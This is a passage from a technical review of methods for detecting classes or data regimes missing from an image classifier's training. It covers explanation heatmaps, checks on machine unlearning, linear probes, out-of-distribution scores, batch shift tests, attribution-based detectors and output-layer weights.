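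About half to two thirds of the models' reported findings were wrong. The Grad-CAM score distinguished correct findings from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62. The model's own confidence did better, at 0.61 to 0.69. A map can therefore be anatomically plausible when the finding is wrong, and a radiologist who only checks that the heat lies on the chest would miss most such errors. Chapagai and colleagues measured only this property, so a radiologist who also considers the heat's exact position might do better.

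### Comparing training images with new ones

People do much better when they can see the training images. In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people to find out how new face photographs differed from a training set that lacked certain attributes, such as glasses, smiles and neckties. In the most successful version of the task, the software ranked the new photographs by how unusual they were compared with the training set. When a participant selected one, the software showed similar training photographs beside similar new ones.

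Of the 15 people who used this version, 13 noticed that smiles were new, seven noticed glasses and four noticed neckties. On average they found 53% of the missing attributes, and 85% of the differences they named were real. In a second task, all 15 noticed hats, but only six noticed facial hair.

Participants in Olson and colleagues' study could name what was missing because they could see both sets of images. The study used no explanation maps, and participants did not need to know anything about a classifier. This comparison requires both the training set and new images that contain what the training set lacks, so someone who has only the trained model cannot make it.

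## Heatmaps as evidence that a class has been removed

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. The usual motive is legal, because European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Retraining a large model after every request is expensive. Researchers judge an unlearned model by comparing it with one trained from scratch without the data. If the data to be forgotten are all the images of one class, the retrained model is a missing-class model, so work on unlearning provides many more examples of missing classes than the three that Denain and Steinhardt tested. Some of this work also uses explanation maps to confirm that a model no longer relies on what it was supposed to forget.

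### A counter that should ignore people

Pujol Vidal, Johansen and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Machine Unlearning with Explainable AI*, studied a network that counts objects in thermal images of a harbour front. It is a regression model, so it outputs a single number rather than a score for each class. The original network learned to count people, bicycles, motorcycles and other vehicles together. They then subtracted the number of people from every label and trained a second network from scratch on the new counts.

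Four unlearned networks started from the original network's weights and trained on the new counts for three passes over the data instead of ten. One had no other change. For two others, the researchers first removed or reset the 95% of weights closest to zero, and for the last they added random noise to the convolutional weights.

The heatmaps came from SIDU, a method that turns the feature maps of the last convolutional layer into masks and weights each mask by its effect on the output and its distinctiveness. Let H be a heatmap, and let M be 1 inside the boxes around the chosen objects and 0 elsewhere. Heatmap Coverage is the share of the heat that falls inside the boxes, averaged over the images:

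HC = average of ΣHM / ΣH.

Attention Shift measures how much an unlearned network's heatmap H_u differs from the original network's heatmap H_o of the same image:

AS = average of std(H_u − H_o),

where std is the standard deviation over the pixels.

| Network | Average counting error | Heat on other objects | Heat on people | Attention Shift (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.04 | 0.39% | 0.40% | – |
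| Retrained | 0.55 | 0.33% | 0.12% | 2.09 |
| Unlearned, no other change | 0.61 | 0.68% | 0.28% | 1.43 |
| Unlearned, weights removed | 0.61 | 0.64% | 0.25% | 1.39 |
| Unlearned, weights reset | 0.57 | 0.55% | 0.22% | 1.49 |
| Unlearned, noise added | 0.59 | 0.76% | 0.20% | 1.49 |

The heat on people fell by 69% in the retrained network and by 30% to 50% in the unlearned ones. Pujol Vidal and colleagues conclude that the unlearned networks rely less on people but still show traces of them.

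These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how much of each image the boxes cover, which the researchers do not report. A heatmap spread evenly over the image would have coverage equal to the boxes' share of the area. If the boxes around people cover 0.2% of the image, the retrained network's maps put less heat on people than an even spread would, but if they cover 0.1%, the maps still put slightly more. Riders are another problem because heat on a bicycle also falls inside the rider's box.

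Attention Shift doesn't depend on where heat moves, so heat that moves from one car to another counts as much as heat that moves from a person to a car. The retrained network also started from new random weights, while the unlearned networks started from the original network's weights, so it would probably have had a higher Attention Shift even if its labels had still included people. A second network trained from new random weights on the original labels would have shown how large this effect was.

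The retrained counter is also not strictly a missing-class model. Its training images still contained people, and the new labels trained it not to count them, whereas a classifier trained without images of backpacks gets no such signal about backpacks. The counter has only one output, which originally rose with every person in view, so a map of that output was likely to change. Denain and Steinhardt's maps explained the top predicted class, usually one that the network had learned well, and their results for missing classes were mostly near chance. The harbour experiment therefore shows that heatmaps can respond to removal in an easier case than a missing class.

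### Three examples

*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) compared Grad-CAM maps from an original, an unlearned and a retrained network. The study removed 5,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, chosen at random from all ten classes, so no class was missing. The retrained network still classified 86% of the removed images correctly.

One of their three examples is a removed photograph of a bird. The original network classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.999, while the unlearned and retrained networks both classified it as a cat. The unlearned network's heatmap was more diffuse than the original's, which the researchers interpret as a loss of features specific to birds. But the retrained network misclassifies only 14% of the removed images, including this one, so the example is not typical.

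The second example is a test image of an automobile that was not in any network's training data. The original network classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.998, but its map at the chosen layer was almost empty. The maps from the other two networks followed the car's edges and body lines. The third example is a removed photograph of a ship, shown with a very similar one that stayed in the training set. After unlearning, the map of the removed photograph shrank from broad areas to a few small ones, and the map of the other photograph also became more diffuse.

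The automobile is enough to disprove the rule that an almost empty map means the network lacks the class, at least at an early layer like the one used here. It also shows that a map can change dramatically when neither the image nor its class has been removed. But three examples are too few to show how often a pattern occurs. Even if all three had been chosen at random and had shown the same change, a change that affects only 37% of images would produce that result one time in 20.

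### Why a changed map is weak evidence of absence

Someone checking an unlearned model has two advantages over an investigator with a single unfamiliar model. They know which class should be gone, so they can collect images of it and draw the boxes around objects that Heatmap Coverage requires. They also have the original model, which learned the class. The original is a better comparison than Denain and Steinhardt's reference models, because an unlearned model starts from the original's weights and so differs from it less by chance.

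Even with both advantages, a changed map may reflect only a change in the final layer. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, applied several unlearning methods both to whole networks and to the final layer alone, which left the feature extractor unchanged. One method continues training with random labels on the images to be forgotten. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% in both cases. Accuracy on the other nine classes was 92.9% when the whole network changed and 93.4% when only the final layer did.

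If unlearning reverses the signs of a class's final-layer weights, the Grad-CAM map for that class can go blank, like the empty slot's map in the earlier dog example, even though the network still computes every feature of the object. Gao and colleagues proved that this kind of reversal is the best solution for one common unlearning method, assuming that each class's features lie at a single point, that these points are evenly spread, and that they stay fixed during unlearning.

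The opposite error is also possible, because features can differ without changing the maps. In a network that averages its last feature maps, the Grad-CAM map for class k depends on the features in each cell only through their weighted sum with w_k. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 features and ten weight vectors, so at least 502 independent directions in its feature space affect neither the logits nor these maps. Cai and colleagues had to delete these directions in their unlearning method, because a newly trained classifier could otherwise use them to recognise the removed classes.

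### Reading out a class that the network never saw

Researchers use a linear probe to find out what the features contain. Cai and colleagues, for example, fitted a new final layer to frozen features using labelled images of every class. Gao and colleagues ran the same test on networks trained from scratch without certain classes. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50 for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. They also tried a simpler rule that assigns each image to the class whose average features are closest to the image's own.

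The table gives accuracy on the left-out classes. The retrained networks' own outputs scored 0% on all of them.

| Data set | Classes left out | Probe on normal network | Probe on retrained network | Nearest average on retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 94% | 77% | 47% |
| | 3 | 94% | 67% | 37% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 75% | 85% | 70% |
| | 10 | 76% | 61% | 43% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 | 61% | 46% | 71% |
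| | 20 | 66% | 30% | 44% |

Guessing would give 10%, 1% and 0.5% on the three data sets, so the features separate classes that the network never saw. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the ability of learned features to transfer to new tasks. For this reason, *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) compares a probe's success on an unlearned model with its success on a retrained one, and counts only the excess as a trace of the removed data.

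The single-class results for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are imprecise because they average over only five classes, with 100 or 50 test images each. On Tiny-ImageNet, the probe's accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 points across classes.

These figures may also overstate how well the features separate the unseen class, because a probe can score well on a class by assigning too many images to it. On CIFAR-10, the retrained networks' own outputs were right for 94.7% of images from the other nine classes, but the probe was right for only 90.5%, a difference of about 380 of the 9,000 test images. If the probe assigned all 380 to the unseen class, about a third of the images it placed there would belong to other classes. The same effect might explain why the probe did better on an unseen CIFAR-100 class than on one the network had trained on.

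Leaving out more classes lowered the probe's accuracy on every data set. This must be partly because the probe then has to tell several unseen classes apart. The ten classes left out of CIFAR-100 also made up two complete groups of related classes, so the network had fewer similar classes from which to learn useful features.

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) similarly argues that when classes are removed at random, the remaining ones may teach a network much the same features. It recommends removing a whole set of classes related to a later task, such as recognising birds, and then testing the features on that task. It also provides some evidence from ResNet-50 and ImageNet, which Denain and Steinhardt also used. After the network was retrained without 100 random classes, a two-dimensional plot of its features still showed a distinct cluster for each class plotted. Such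 plots are weaker evidence than a probe's accuracy.

### How much the features change

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, obtained a much lower result, also using CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. Their probe recognised only 45% of the left-out class in a retrained network, compared with 98% in the original. They conclude that the class is no longer linearly separable in the retrained network.

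The choice of class probably does not explain the difference from Gao and colleagues' 77%, because that figure averages all ten classes and has a standard deviation of under 5 points. The probe may explain some of it, since Yong and colleagues trained theirs for only ten passes with a small learning rate, and a poorly fitted probe underestimates what the features contain. Their networks also started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, which makes the two experiments harder to compare. Even so, 45% is well above the 10% expected from guessing.

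Yong and colleagues also compared the features directly, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of X contain the features of one image in one network, and let each row of Y contain the features of the same image in another network, with the average subtracted from each feature. Then

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

The matrix XXᵀ records how similar each pair of images is within the first network, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by the matrices' sizes makes the score 1 if the two patterns of similarity are the same.

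The researchers trained ten networks without the class, using different random seeds, and used the differences between them to estimate how much CKA varies by chance.

| Images | Original and retrained networks | Expected range between two retrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Left-out class | 0.580 | 0.777 to 0.836 |
| Other nine classes | 0.916 | 0.914 to 0.936 |

For the other nine classes, leaving the class out changed the features about as little as changing the random seed. This fits Denain and Steinhardt's detection test, in which the 50 random images rarely included the missing class.

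The features of the left-out class changed far more than chance would explain, so leaving out a class does affect the feature extractor. This is compatible with the probe results, because CKA on images of a single class measures how those images are arranged relative to one another. That arrangement can change a lot while the class remains separate from the others.

Comparing features might therefore identify the affected images where comparing pictures fails. Yong and colleagues did not test this directly, because they compared the normal network with ten reference networks that all lacked the class. The effect may also be smaller when one class is missing out of 1,000 instead of ten.

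It also matters where in the network the change occurs. CKA between the original network and one retrained network was about 0.9 at each of the first three of four stages, even on images of the left-out class. The two networks differed greatly only at the last stage, just before the final layer. If ImageNet networks behave the same way, caricatures of earlier layers would have had little chance of revealing a missing class.

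## Scores that flag unfamiliar inputs

A missing class mainly changes the final layer and the features just before it. An investigator can analyse these values directly instead of visualising them. The simplest checks need only the predicted labels.

### Accuracy and prediction counts by class

A classifier has 0% accuracy on a missing class, and a few labelled images of each class are usually enough to detect this. If a network recognises a class 75% of the time, the chance that it gets ten images all wrong is about one in a million. With five images the chance is about one in 1,000, so among 1,000 such classes one would probably look missing by accident. Hard classes need more images. At 20% accuracy, a network has an 11% chance of getting all of ten images wrong, but only about a one in 70,000 chance of getting all of 50 wrong.

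An investigator without labels can run the classifier on a collection of images and count how often it predicts each class. On ImageNet's validation set the average is 50 predictions per class, but a class missing from training would get almost none, because training only pushed its logit down. The counts also show which class is missing. However, the collection has to include objects from every class being checked, since even a normal network rarely predicts "backpack" for photographs of fish. It also has to be large, because if each class is expected to get about five predictions, about seven of 1,000 normal classes will get none by chance.

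Neither check works for a class outside the label set, because the classifier has no corresponding output to count. Detecting an unseen data regime requires computing accuracy separately for each condition, such as day and night, so someone must first think of the condition.

### How the scores work

Out-of-distribution (OOD) scores rate one image at a time and need no label for it. A high score should mean that the image resembles the training data, and the user flags every image that scores below a chosen threshold. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) divide the common scores into those based on logits and those based on features.

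The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, max_k p_k. An image with logits (6, 1, 0) scores 0.99 and one with logits (2, 1.8, 1.5) scores 0.41, so a threshold that flags scores below 0.5 flags only the second. Suppose the first image shows a spaniel of a breed missing from the training data, and the logit of 6 belongs to a similar breed. The classifier mislabels the image, but the threshold doesn't flag it because its score is 0.99.

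The energy score uses the overall size of the logits:

s = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)).

The energy score is 6.01 for the first image, the spaniel, and 2.89 for the second. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits (3, −2, −3) also give a top probability of 0.99, but their energy score is only 3.01. Energy can therefore flag an image that produces low logits for every class. An empty slot hardly affects either score. If its logit were −5, it would add 0.007 to the spaniel's sum of exponentials, which is 407.

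Feature-based scores measure how far an image's features h lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score uses the average features μ_c of each class and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features normally vary:

s = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Suppose one feature has variance 4, another has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. An image that is 4 units from the nearest class average in the first feature has a distance of 16/4 = 4. An image 2 units away in the second has a distance of 4/0.25 = 16, because that feature normally varies much less than the first.

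The nearest-neighbour score is −‖h − h_(k)‖, where h_(k) is the k-th closest feature vector to h among the training images. It makes no assumption about the shape of each class.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. It first finds the directions in which the training features vary most. If the columns of P are these directions and o is a fixed centre, the residual is the part of the features that they leave out:

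r = (I − PPᵀ)(h − o).

ViM multiplies the residual's length by a constant α and treats the result as the logit of an extra class. The score is 1 minus the softmax probability of that class. With the spaniel's logits of (6, 1, 0), an extra logit of 1 would get a probability of 0.7%, and an extra logit of 5 would get 27%. ViM can therefore flag a confident mistake, but only if the features contain something unusual.

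The first two scores need only the model's outputs, while the other three need the training images or statistics computed from them. Someone who has the labelled training set can find an empty class by counting labels, so these three are more useful for finding gaps that the labels don't show, or for monitoring a model in use.

### Results for near and far classes

Benchmarks distinguish unseen classes that resemble the training classes ("near") from those that do not ("far"). As *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) sets out, the standard benchmark OpenOOD counts the image sets SSB-hard and NINCO as near to ImageNet, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, report these AUROC values for a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes:

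| Score | SSB-hard (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) | OpenImage-O (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Energy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| ViM | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Every score did worse on the near set, where the more elaborate scores did no better than plain softmax. Researchers also often report the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. For softmax, this share was 66% on SSB-hard and 35% on iNaturalist.

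*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds a harder benchmark from labelling errors in ImageNet. It starts with 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators confirmed that 655 of these show something identifiable outside the label set, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. More than half of the 655 show a close relative of the class in the original label. Because the images come from ImageNet, a detector cannot succeed merely by detecting a different source of photographs.

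Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The best combination of detector and network accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images, and the best detector for ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%. Every combination in the study, which also covered vision-language models, accepted at least 51%.

If missing spaniels behaved like these images, the best combination would flag about 18 of the 50 in ImageNet's validation set, and the best detector for ResNet-50 would flag about ten. Either would also flag 5% of the familiar images, or about 2,500. At the same false-alarm rate, Grad-CAM's best result in Denain and Steinhardt's localisation test corresponds to about 17 of the 50. OOD scores may therefore be no better than the best explanation map for closely related classes, but they don't need a dozen reference models. Testing both methods on the same missing-class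 models would give a more reliable comparison.

No score is best for every network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained in different ways. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) report in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that none of the detectors was best for all the training methods. In their own tests on convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best when the unfamiliar classes were similar to the training classes, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive when they were less similar. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier could also predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network from how tightly its features cluster by class, without using any unfamiliar images.

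### Predicting errors in a new data regime

Small changes in data regime are also hard to detect. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) found that detectors of this kind performed poorly on slight shifts away from ImageNet. On larger shifts, most reached an AUROC of only 0.74 to 0.76.

Often the more practical aim is to predict which answers are wrong. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) presents CANARY, a score for this purpose. Softmax confidence is a single number, so features can change in many ways without affecting it. CANARY therefore adds information from the residual, the part of the features outside the directions in which they vary most.

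It first computes residuals for the training images that the classifier gets right, leaving out the 512 main directions. For a new image, it measures the distance from its residual to the 100th closest residual among training images of the predicted class. It then compares this distance with those of correctly classified validation images. The result, s_r, is the share of them with a larger distance, so a small s_r means an unusual image. The same procedure turns the softmax confidence into a value s_m. The final score is

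S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r,

where the weight w comes from ordinary validation images.

For example, suppose w is 0.9 and two images both have an s_m of 0.6. The first has an s_r of 0.6 and scores −0.51. The second has an s_r of 0.01 and scores −0.92, the same as an image with an s_r of 0.6 and an s_m of only 0.38. An unusual residual can therefore lower the ranking of an answer that seemed fairly confident.

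Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet networks on 77 shifted sets each, including photographs with added noise or blur and artistic renditions of objects. By their main measure, CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 tests. The gains were mostly small, however. The table shows the average probability that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one:

| Network | Softmax confidence | CANARY |
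|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.855 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.858 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.841 |

CANARY's main advantage is that it almost never does worse than softmax. Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs can be very bad at predicting errors. On ViT-B/16, the nearest-neighbour score reached only 0.49 and the Mahalanobis score only 0.42.

The networks had trained on every class in the test images, so the results concern unseen data regimes, not missing classes. Shin and Kim also acknowledge that CANARY cannot catch an image that looks typical of the wrong class. A spaniel whose features resemble those of a similar breed could be one example.

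### Testing a batch of images

A weak signal becomes clearer when many images share it. Batch tests compare the features of a group of new images with those of a reference set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, takes one number per image, such as a single feature, and finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max_t |F_new(t) − F_ref(t)|,

where F(t) is the share of images with a value of at most t. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, the test reports a shift.

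In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others, using only classes that the collections shared. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of the new collections. Six scores for single images separated the original photographs from the new ones with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.77. Almansour and Tonguz also ran tests on batches of 16, 32 or 64 photographs. Some tests needed the larger batches, but the Cramér–von Mises test detected the shift consistently even with 16.

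Averaging scores over a batch makes a difference between collections easier to detect. If single-image scores follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.77 means the two collections' average scores differ by about one standard deviation. The average of 16 scores has a standard error of a quarter of a standard deviation, so that difference is four standard errors. But every photograph in these batches came from the new collection. If only a tenth did, the average would move by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is less than one standard error even with 64 photographs. A missing class that makes up one image in 1,000 would have no visible effect.

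The reported detection rate also covers only shifted batches, so a test that often raised false alarms could still score well. Even a real shift may be harmless. On another aerial collection, the vision transformer's accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 93.3%.

### Detectors built from explanations

Denain and Steinhardt tested whether visualisations look different between models. Other researchers have used the numbers behind explanation maps to tell familiar from unfamiliar images within a single model. Their results are the best reason to think that these numbers contain useful information.

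*GAIA* (2023) examines the gradients of the outputs with respect to the feature maps. One version, GAIA-Z, takes the gradient of the top predicted class and calculates the share of its values that are nonzero. Unfamiliar images tend to have fewer zeros, so their attributions are spread over more units. The other version, GAIA-A, averages the gradients over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does, but uses the outputs for all classes.

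On CIFAR-10, GAIA-Z accepted only 3.3% of the unfamiliar images at the usual threshold, while the best competing method accepted 26.4%. These are average AUROC values for an ImageNet classifier, tested on images of plants and animals, two sets of scenes, and textures:

| Method | Based on | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | Outputs | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbour | Features | 0.85 |
| GAIA-Z | Attribution gradients | 0.87 |
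| GAIA-A | Attribution gradients | 0.92 |
| ASH | Features | 0.93 |

ASH removes or rescales feature values before computing the logits and, unlike GAIA, needs careful tuning. When GAIA-A used only the top predicted class, as Denain and Steinhardt's maps did, its AUROC fell to 0.78. GAIA-Z reached 0.87 with the top class alone, so an explanation of that class can still be informative. But GAIA-Z's score depends on how many gradients are exactly zero, and someone looking at a heatmap would not see that count.

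Most of these test sets were unlike the training classes. On CIFAR-100, where the Tiny-ImageNet images count as similar to the training classes, GAIA-Z scored 0.73 with one of the two networks, below softmax at 0.78, while GAIA-A scored 0.90. GAIA also performs worse on vision transformers.

A successor tested classes closer to those in the training data. Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues (2025), in *NERO*, trained classifiers on healthy anatomical landmarks in endoscopy images and treated diseases and treatments as unseen classes. NERO calculates how much each feature contributes to the outputs, then measures the distance from this pattern to the average pattern of each known class. This is its AUROC next to the best competing result:

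| Data set | Network | NERO | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-v2 | ResNet-18 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Kvasir-v2 | Transformer | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| GastroVision | ResNet-18 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GastroVision | Transformer | 0.82 | 0.77 |

NERO ranked first only once by this measure, although it accepted the fewest unseen images in three of the four settings. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) uses another property of gradients. The directions that strengthen the predicted class are fairly consistent around a familiar image but conflict around an unfamiliar one. The method suppresses the features that produce false confidence.

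*Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trains a decoder to turn features into a heatmap, rather than explaining an existing output. The heatmap should be blank for familiar images and, for unfamiliar ones, mark the regions that differ from the closest training image. This could help people identify what is new, but the decoder needs unfamiliar images during training.

Batch tests can also use explanations. *Explanation Shift* (2023) compares the distribution of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input variables, between old and new data. In one test, two variables were independent in the old data but had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. Each variable's own distribution was unchanged, so tests on single variables found no difference, but the Shapley values changed. However, with 50,000 samples, a direct test of the correlation would also detect the change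 easily. The original version, *Explanation Shift* (2022), presents the method as a tool for tabular data, so its results may not carry over to images.

### Whether attributions add anything to the features

An attribution computed at a layer adds no information to that layer's activations, though it can present the information in a form that is easier to use. Once the weights are fixed, the activations determine all later activations, the output and the gradient at that layer, so two images with identical activations there will have identical attributions.

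Part of GAIA-A uses even less information. It differentiates the sum of the log-probabilities of all C classes. For a linear final layer, the gradient with respect to the features is

Σ_c w_c − C Σ_c p_c w_c.

Because the weights are fixed, the size of this gradient depends only on the softmax probabilities, and it is zero when all classes are equally likely. GAIA-A divides by the square root of this size, so uncertain predictions tend to get higher anomaly scores. This part alone had an AUROC of 0.84, which is better than the maximum softmax probability, although both use the same outputs. Gradients from inside the network reached 0.85 alone, and combining the two parts reached 0.92.

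NERO is also a function of the last features and the final layer's weights. It defines the relevance of feature j as

r_j = Σ_c (h_j w_{c,j} / z_c) ŷ_c,

where ŷ_c is the network's output for class c. If ŷ_c is the logit z_c, the two cancel and r_j is just h_j times a fixed number. The contribution of the biases would then be the same for every image. Chhetri and colleagues found that the bias contribution helps to detect unseen classes, so they presumably used another output, such as the probabilities. Either way, NERO cannot separate two images with the same features.

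*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that if two inputs get different predictions, their Shapley values must also differ, but inputs with different Shapley values can get the same prediction. For the model f(x) = x₁ + x₂, suppose x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and the two ranges are then swapped. The distribution of predictions stays the same, but the Shapley values change. An explanation can therefore reveal a shift that doesn't show in the predictions, though in this example the inputs reveal it just as well.

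Summarising features with attributions can help in practice, because a simple distance treats many irrelevant features as important. GAIA-A, which uses attributions, did better than the nearest-neighbour score on ImageNet, but ASH, which doesn't use them, did slightly better still. The evidence supports attributions as one useful way to summarise features, but it doesn't show that they provide information other detectors lack.

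Stoica and colleagues use a different kind of explanation. A counterfactual is a small change to an input that would make the classifier choose another class. Their score is the average distance to a counterfactual for each of the other classes, divided by the distance from the image to the average training image:

s = (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{c≠ŷ} ‖h_c − h‖ / ‖h − μ‖.

Here ŷ is the predicted class, h_c is the counterfactual for class c, and μ is the average of the training features. Unfamiliar images tend to lie closer to the boundaries between classes, so their scores are lower. In the ImageNet test, each counterfactual was the closest training example with a different prediction, so the score again measures distances between features.

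Its average AUROC over the four sets in the ImageNet-200 table was 0.93, compared with 0.90 for the best competitor. Almost all of that lead came from OpenImage-O. On SSB-hard, the near set, its AUROC was 0.81, about the same as softmax, but it accepted 74% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 66% for softmax. In a smaller test, a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 separated them from the digits 6 to 9 with an AUROC of 0.89.

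### Two objections

Li and colleagues argue that the whole approach measures the wrong thing, because a classifier learns to separate its own classes and does not have to learn what distinguishes them from others. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, because dogs and cats had similar features.

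To estimate how much of the problem a better score could fix, they trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They treated its remaining errors as unavoidable for any feature-based method, although a nonlinear method might do better. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's error was over 5% on a difficult set of unseen classes. A second problem is that most features are irrelevant. Choosing the best directions for one unfamiliar set raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but those directions worked poorly for other sets.

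Logit-based scores are also poor at distinguishing unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones. Many ImageNet photographs have more than one valid label, and the scores separated these from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Adding an "other" class solves the problem only if the examples in it resemble the images that turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly placed bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice.

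The linear probe results fit this argument well. The probes often recognised a left-out class, but they were trained on labelled images of it, whereas an OOD detector has no such labels and relies on assumptions about which directions matter. Li and colleagues' argument is a strong reason not to treat a high score as proof that an image is familiar. It is a weaker reason to abandon the scores, since they flag many images from far classes and take little compute.

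One objection to using these scores for unseen data regimes is that developers want a classifier to ignore changes in lighting or style, and the better it does so, the less its features reveal the change. Li and colleagues also found that training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images lowered its accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%.

The other objection concerns tests that hold out one class at a time. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, point out that a held-out class can lie in the middle of the remaining ones. A distance score may then rank the held-out images as more normal than the normal images, giving an AUROC below 0.5. To predict when this will happen, they calculate leakage, the share of each image's nearest neighbours that belong to other classes. If eight of an image's ten nearest neighbours belong to other classes,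 its leakage is 0.8.

| Data set | Average leakage | Tests with AUROC below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.24 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.76 | 43% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.78 | 43% |

Reversing the score would not help, because the right direction depends on which class is missing, which an investigator does not know. These results come from raw pixels. With compressed codes learned without labels, the share of tests below 0.5 was 23% for Fashion-MNIST and 50% for each of the other two datasets. A trained classifier's features usually group images by class much better, so the problem should be smaller with them. Researchers who report held-out-class results for a classifier could check this by computing the leakage in its features.

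### From a flagged image to a missing class

None of these scores identifies the missing class. A low score means only that an image is unusual or ambiguous for the model, which may be because it shows a new object, was taken from a strange angle or is blurred. The score also does not indicate how to respond. In Hodge and colleagues' traffic-sign example, a Chinese sign and a rare European one could get the same score, although only the European sign calls for more training data.

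Someone therefore has to examine the flagged images and find what they have in common. Stoica and colleagues make this easier by showing the closest training images from the predicted class and from other classes. In one example, the network trained on the digits 0 to 5 classified an 8 as a 3, although the image's features were closer to those of some 2s. A person who sees that none of these training images matches the flagged one can recognise that it shows a new digit.

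Some of the detectors that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested come closer to naming the object. They use a vision-language model to compare an image with the names of the known classes and a long list of other names. The best-matching name outside the known classes could serve as a guess. But the guess comes from a separate model and still has to be checked against the classifier under investigation.

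## Reading the training classes from the weights

The weights can be evidence of a gap in the training data, even if an investigator has no images to run through the classifier. The simplest check is to look at each class's row of weights and bias in the final layer. If a class had no training examples, training only pushed its output down, so its row and bias should look unusual.

### Inspecting the output layer

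When a classifier is trained on long-tailed data, where a few classes have many images and most have few, the length of each class's weight vector can reflect how common that class was. One experiment in *BBN* (2019) used a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 50 times as many images as the smallest. After ordinary cross-entropy training, the lengths of the ten weight vectors followed the class sizes. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019) also found longer vectors for classes with more images. Even the rarest classes had some images, so these results are only indirect evidence of what happens when a class has none.

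Row length is an unreliable sign of an empty slot because classifiers that behave identically can have rows of different lengths. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Adding the same vector to every row changes the logits for each image in this way. Suppose a classifier has three slots with the rows (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1), and the third slot is empty. Its row is the shortest, with a length of 1.4 compared with 2 for the others. Adding (−2, −2) to every row gives (0, −2), (−2, 0) and (−3, −3). The third row is now the longest, at 4.2, but every image still gets the same probabilities.

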